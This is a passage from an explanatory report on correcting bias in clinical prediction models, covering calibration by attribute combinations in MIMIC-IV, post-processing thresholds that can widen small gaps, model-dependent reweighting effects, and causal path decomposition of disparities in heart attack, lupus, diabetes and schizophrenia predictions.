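The correction removes the 14-point racial gap but opens a gap of about 6 points between women and men. The new gap isn't a reason to reject the correction, because no patient with the event loses an alarm. The same correction would have changed the gap by sex differently in a hospital where equal shares of Black and White patients were women. Correcting for one attribute can therefore have different effects at Stanford and in Boston, even if the model treats each subgroup identically in both places.

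Correcting for combinations of attributes avoids some of this problem. In an experiment on 160,016 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, models predicted whether doctors would admit a patient. One correction adjusted the predicted risks until they roughly matched the observed admission rates in every group. It cut the calibration error in groups defined by both race and gender by 10.6% when applied to each attribute separately, and by 21.2% when applied to the combinations. The advantage was smaller in 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital, where the reductions were 22.7% and 27.2%.

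AUROC on the MIMIC-IV visits stayed at 0.85 with either approach, so some of the calibration gap came from the model's poor use of information it already had. The labels limit what correction can achieve, because doctors in the same emergency department admitted White patients slightly more often than matched Black patients, and a model calibrated to those decisions would reproduce the difference.

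### Small gaps and different models

A correction can also make a small gap worse. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a method that sets a separate alarm threshold for each group after training. The eight evaluations mostly covered lending, education and criminal justice, with one on health care use. The correction narrowed the gap in the share of people flagged in 9 of the 14 cases where that gap exceeded 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap was below 5 points.

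One explanation is that small measured gaps are mostly noise. Thresholds that close such a gap in the training data are fitted to chance differences, which won't recur in new patients. The five failures on large gaps also reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on separate data.

The study of opioid treatment in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* shows the same pattern within one dataset. Reweighting the training patients changed the false positive rate gap between younger and older patients as follows:

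| Model | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Random forest | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Neural network | 4.4 | 7.4 |

The two larger gaps shrank and the two smaller ones grew. The patients and outcomes were the same throughout, so a correction's effect depends on the model as well as on the data. Separate thresholds sometimes narrowed the gap between Black and White patients while raising the false positive rate in both groups. Reweighting had a similar problem in the MIMIC-IV study of ICU deaths, where the reweighted model produced almost no false alarms but missed most deaths.

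### Splitting a gap into causal paths

A more systematic approach is to estimate how a gap arises before choosing a correction. Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, divide the difference between two groups into three parts:

- The direct effect is the difference that remains if the patient's sex or race changes but the rest of the record stays the same.
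- The indirect effect runs through the medical record, such as different symptoms or treatments.
- The spurious effect comes from background factors associated with the attribute, including how often patients visit a doctor.

The team predicted heart attack, lupus and type 2 diabetes with Columbia University's records, and schizophrenia with Medicaid claims. It compared women with men for heart attack and lupus, and Black with White patients for the other two. The table shows the size of each effect in percentage points, first in the recorded diagnoses and then in the model's alarms:

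| Disease | Direct: diagnoses | Direct: alarms | Indirect: diagnoses | Indirect: alarms | Spurious: diagnoses | Spurious: alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lupus | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Schizophrenia | 1.8 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 6.9 |

The table omits directions because the paper interprets the sign of the indirect effect in opposite ways for heart attack and the other diseases.

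Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate the disparities in the data. Part of the increase may come from the alarm threshold, which the researchers chose to balance sensitivity and specificity. If 3% of men and 2% of women have a heart attack, and the model flags 30% of men and 20% of women, the gap grows from 1 to 10 percentage points although the ratio is unchanged. The relative size of the three effects within a model is more informative than this increase.

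For schizophrenia, most of the model's gap came from the direct effect of race, so a correction should target how the model uses race. For heart attack, the larger part ran through the medical record. Leaving out race and gender therefore did little:

| Correction for heart attack | AUROC | Direct effect (points) | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 7.3 | 15.3 |
| No race or gender | 0.814 | More than 5 | More than 14 |
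| Resampling to block the unfair paths | 0.809 | About 0 | 11.1 |
| Only features that differ little between women and men | 0.695 | About 0 | 2.7 |

No correction was best for all four diseases. Resampling removed the direct effect with almost no loss of accuracy, but the indirect effect shrank substantially only when the model lost accuracy. For lupus, leaving out race and gender raised the direct effect from 3.8 to 8.9 points, possibly because other parts of the record reveal a patient's sex. For diabetes, the most accurate model that removed both effects was trained with a penalty on the causal paths and had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.743 for resampling.

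These estimates depend on a simplified causal diagram that uses the number of visits as a proxy for access to care. Errors in the diagnoses also affect them. Doctors miss heart attacks more often in women, partly because women's symptoms can differ from those that doctors consider typical. If a model correctly flagged a woman whose heart attack was missed, this test would count the prediction as wrong, so the drop in AUROC from 0.812 to 0.695 may overstate how much accuracy the model loses from the correction.
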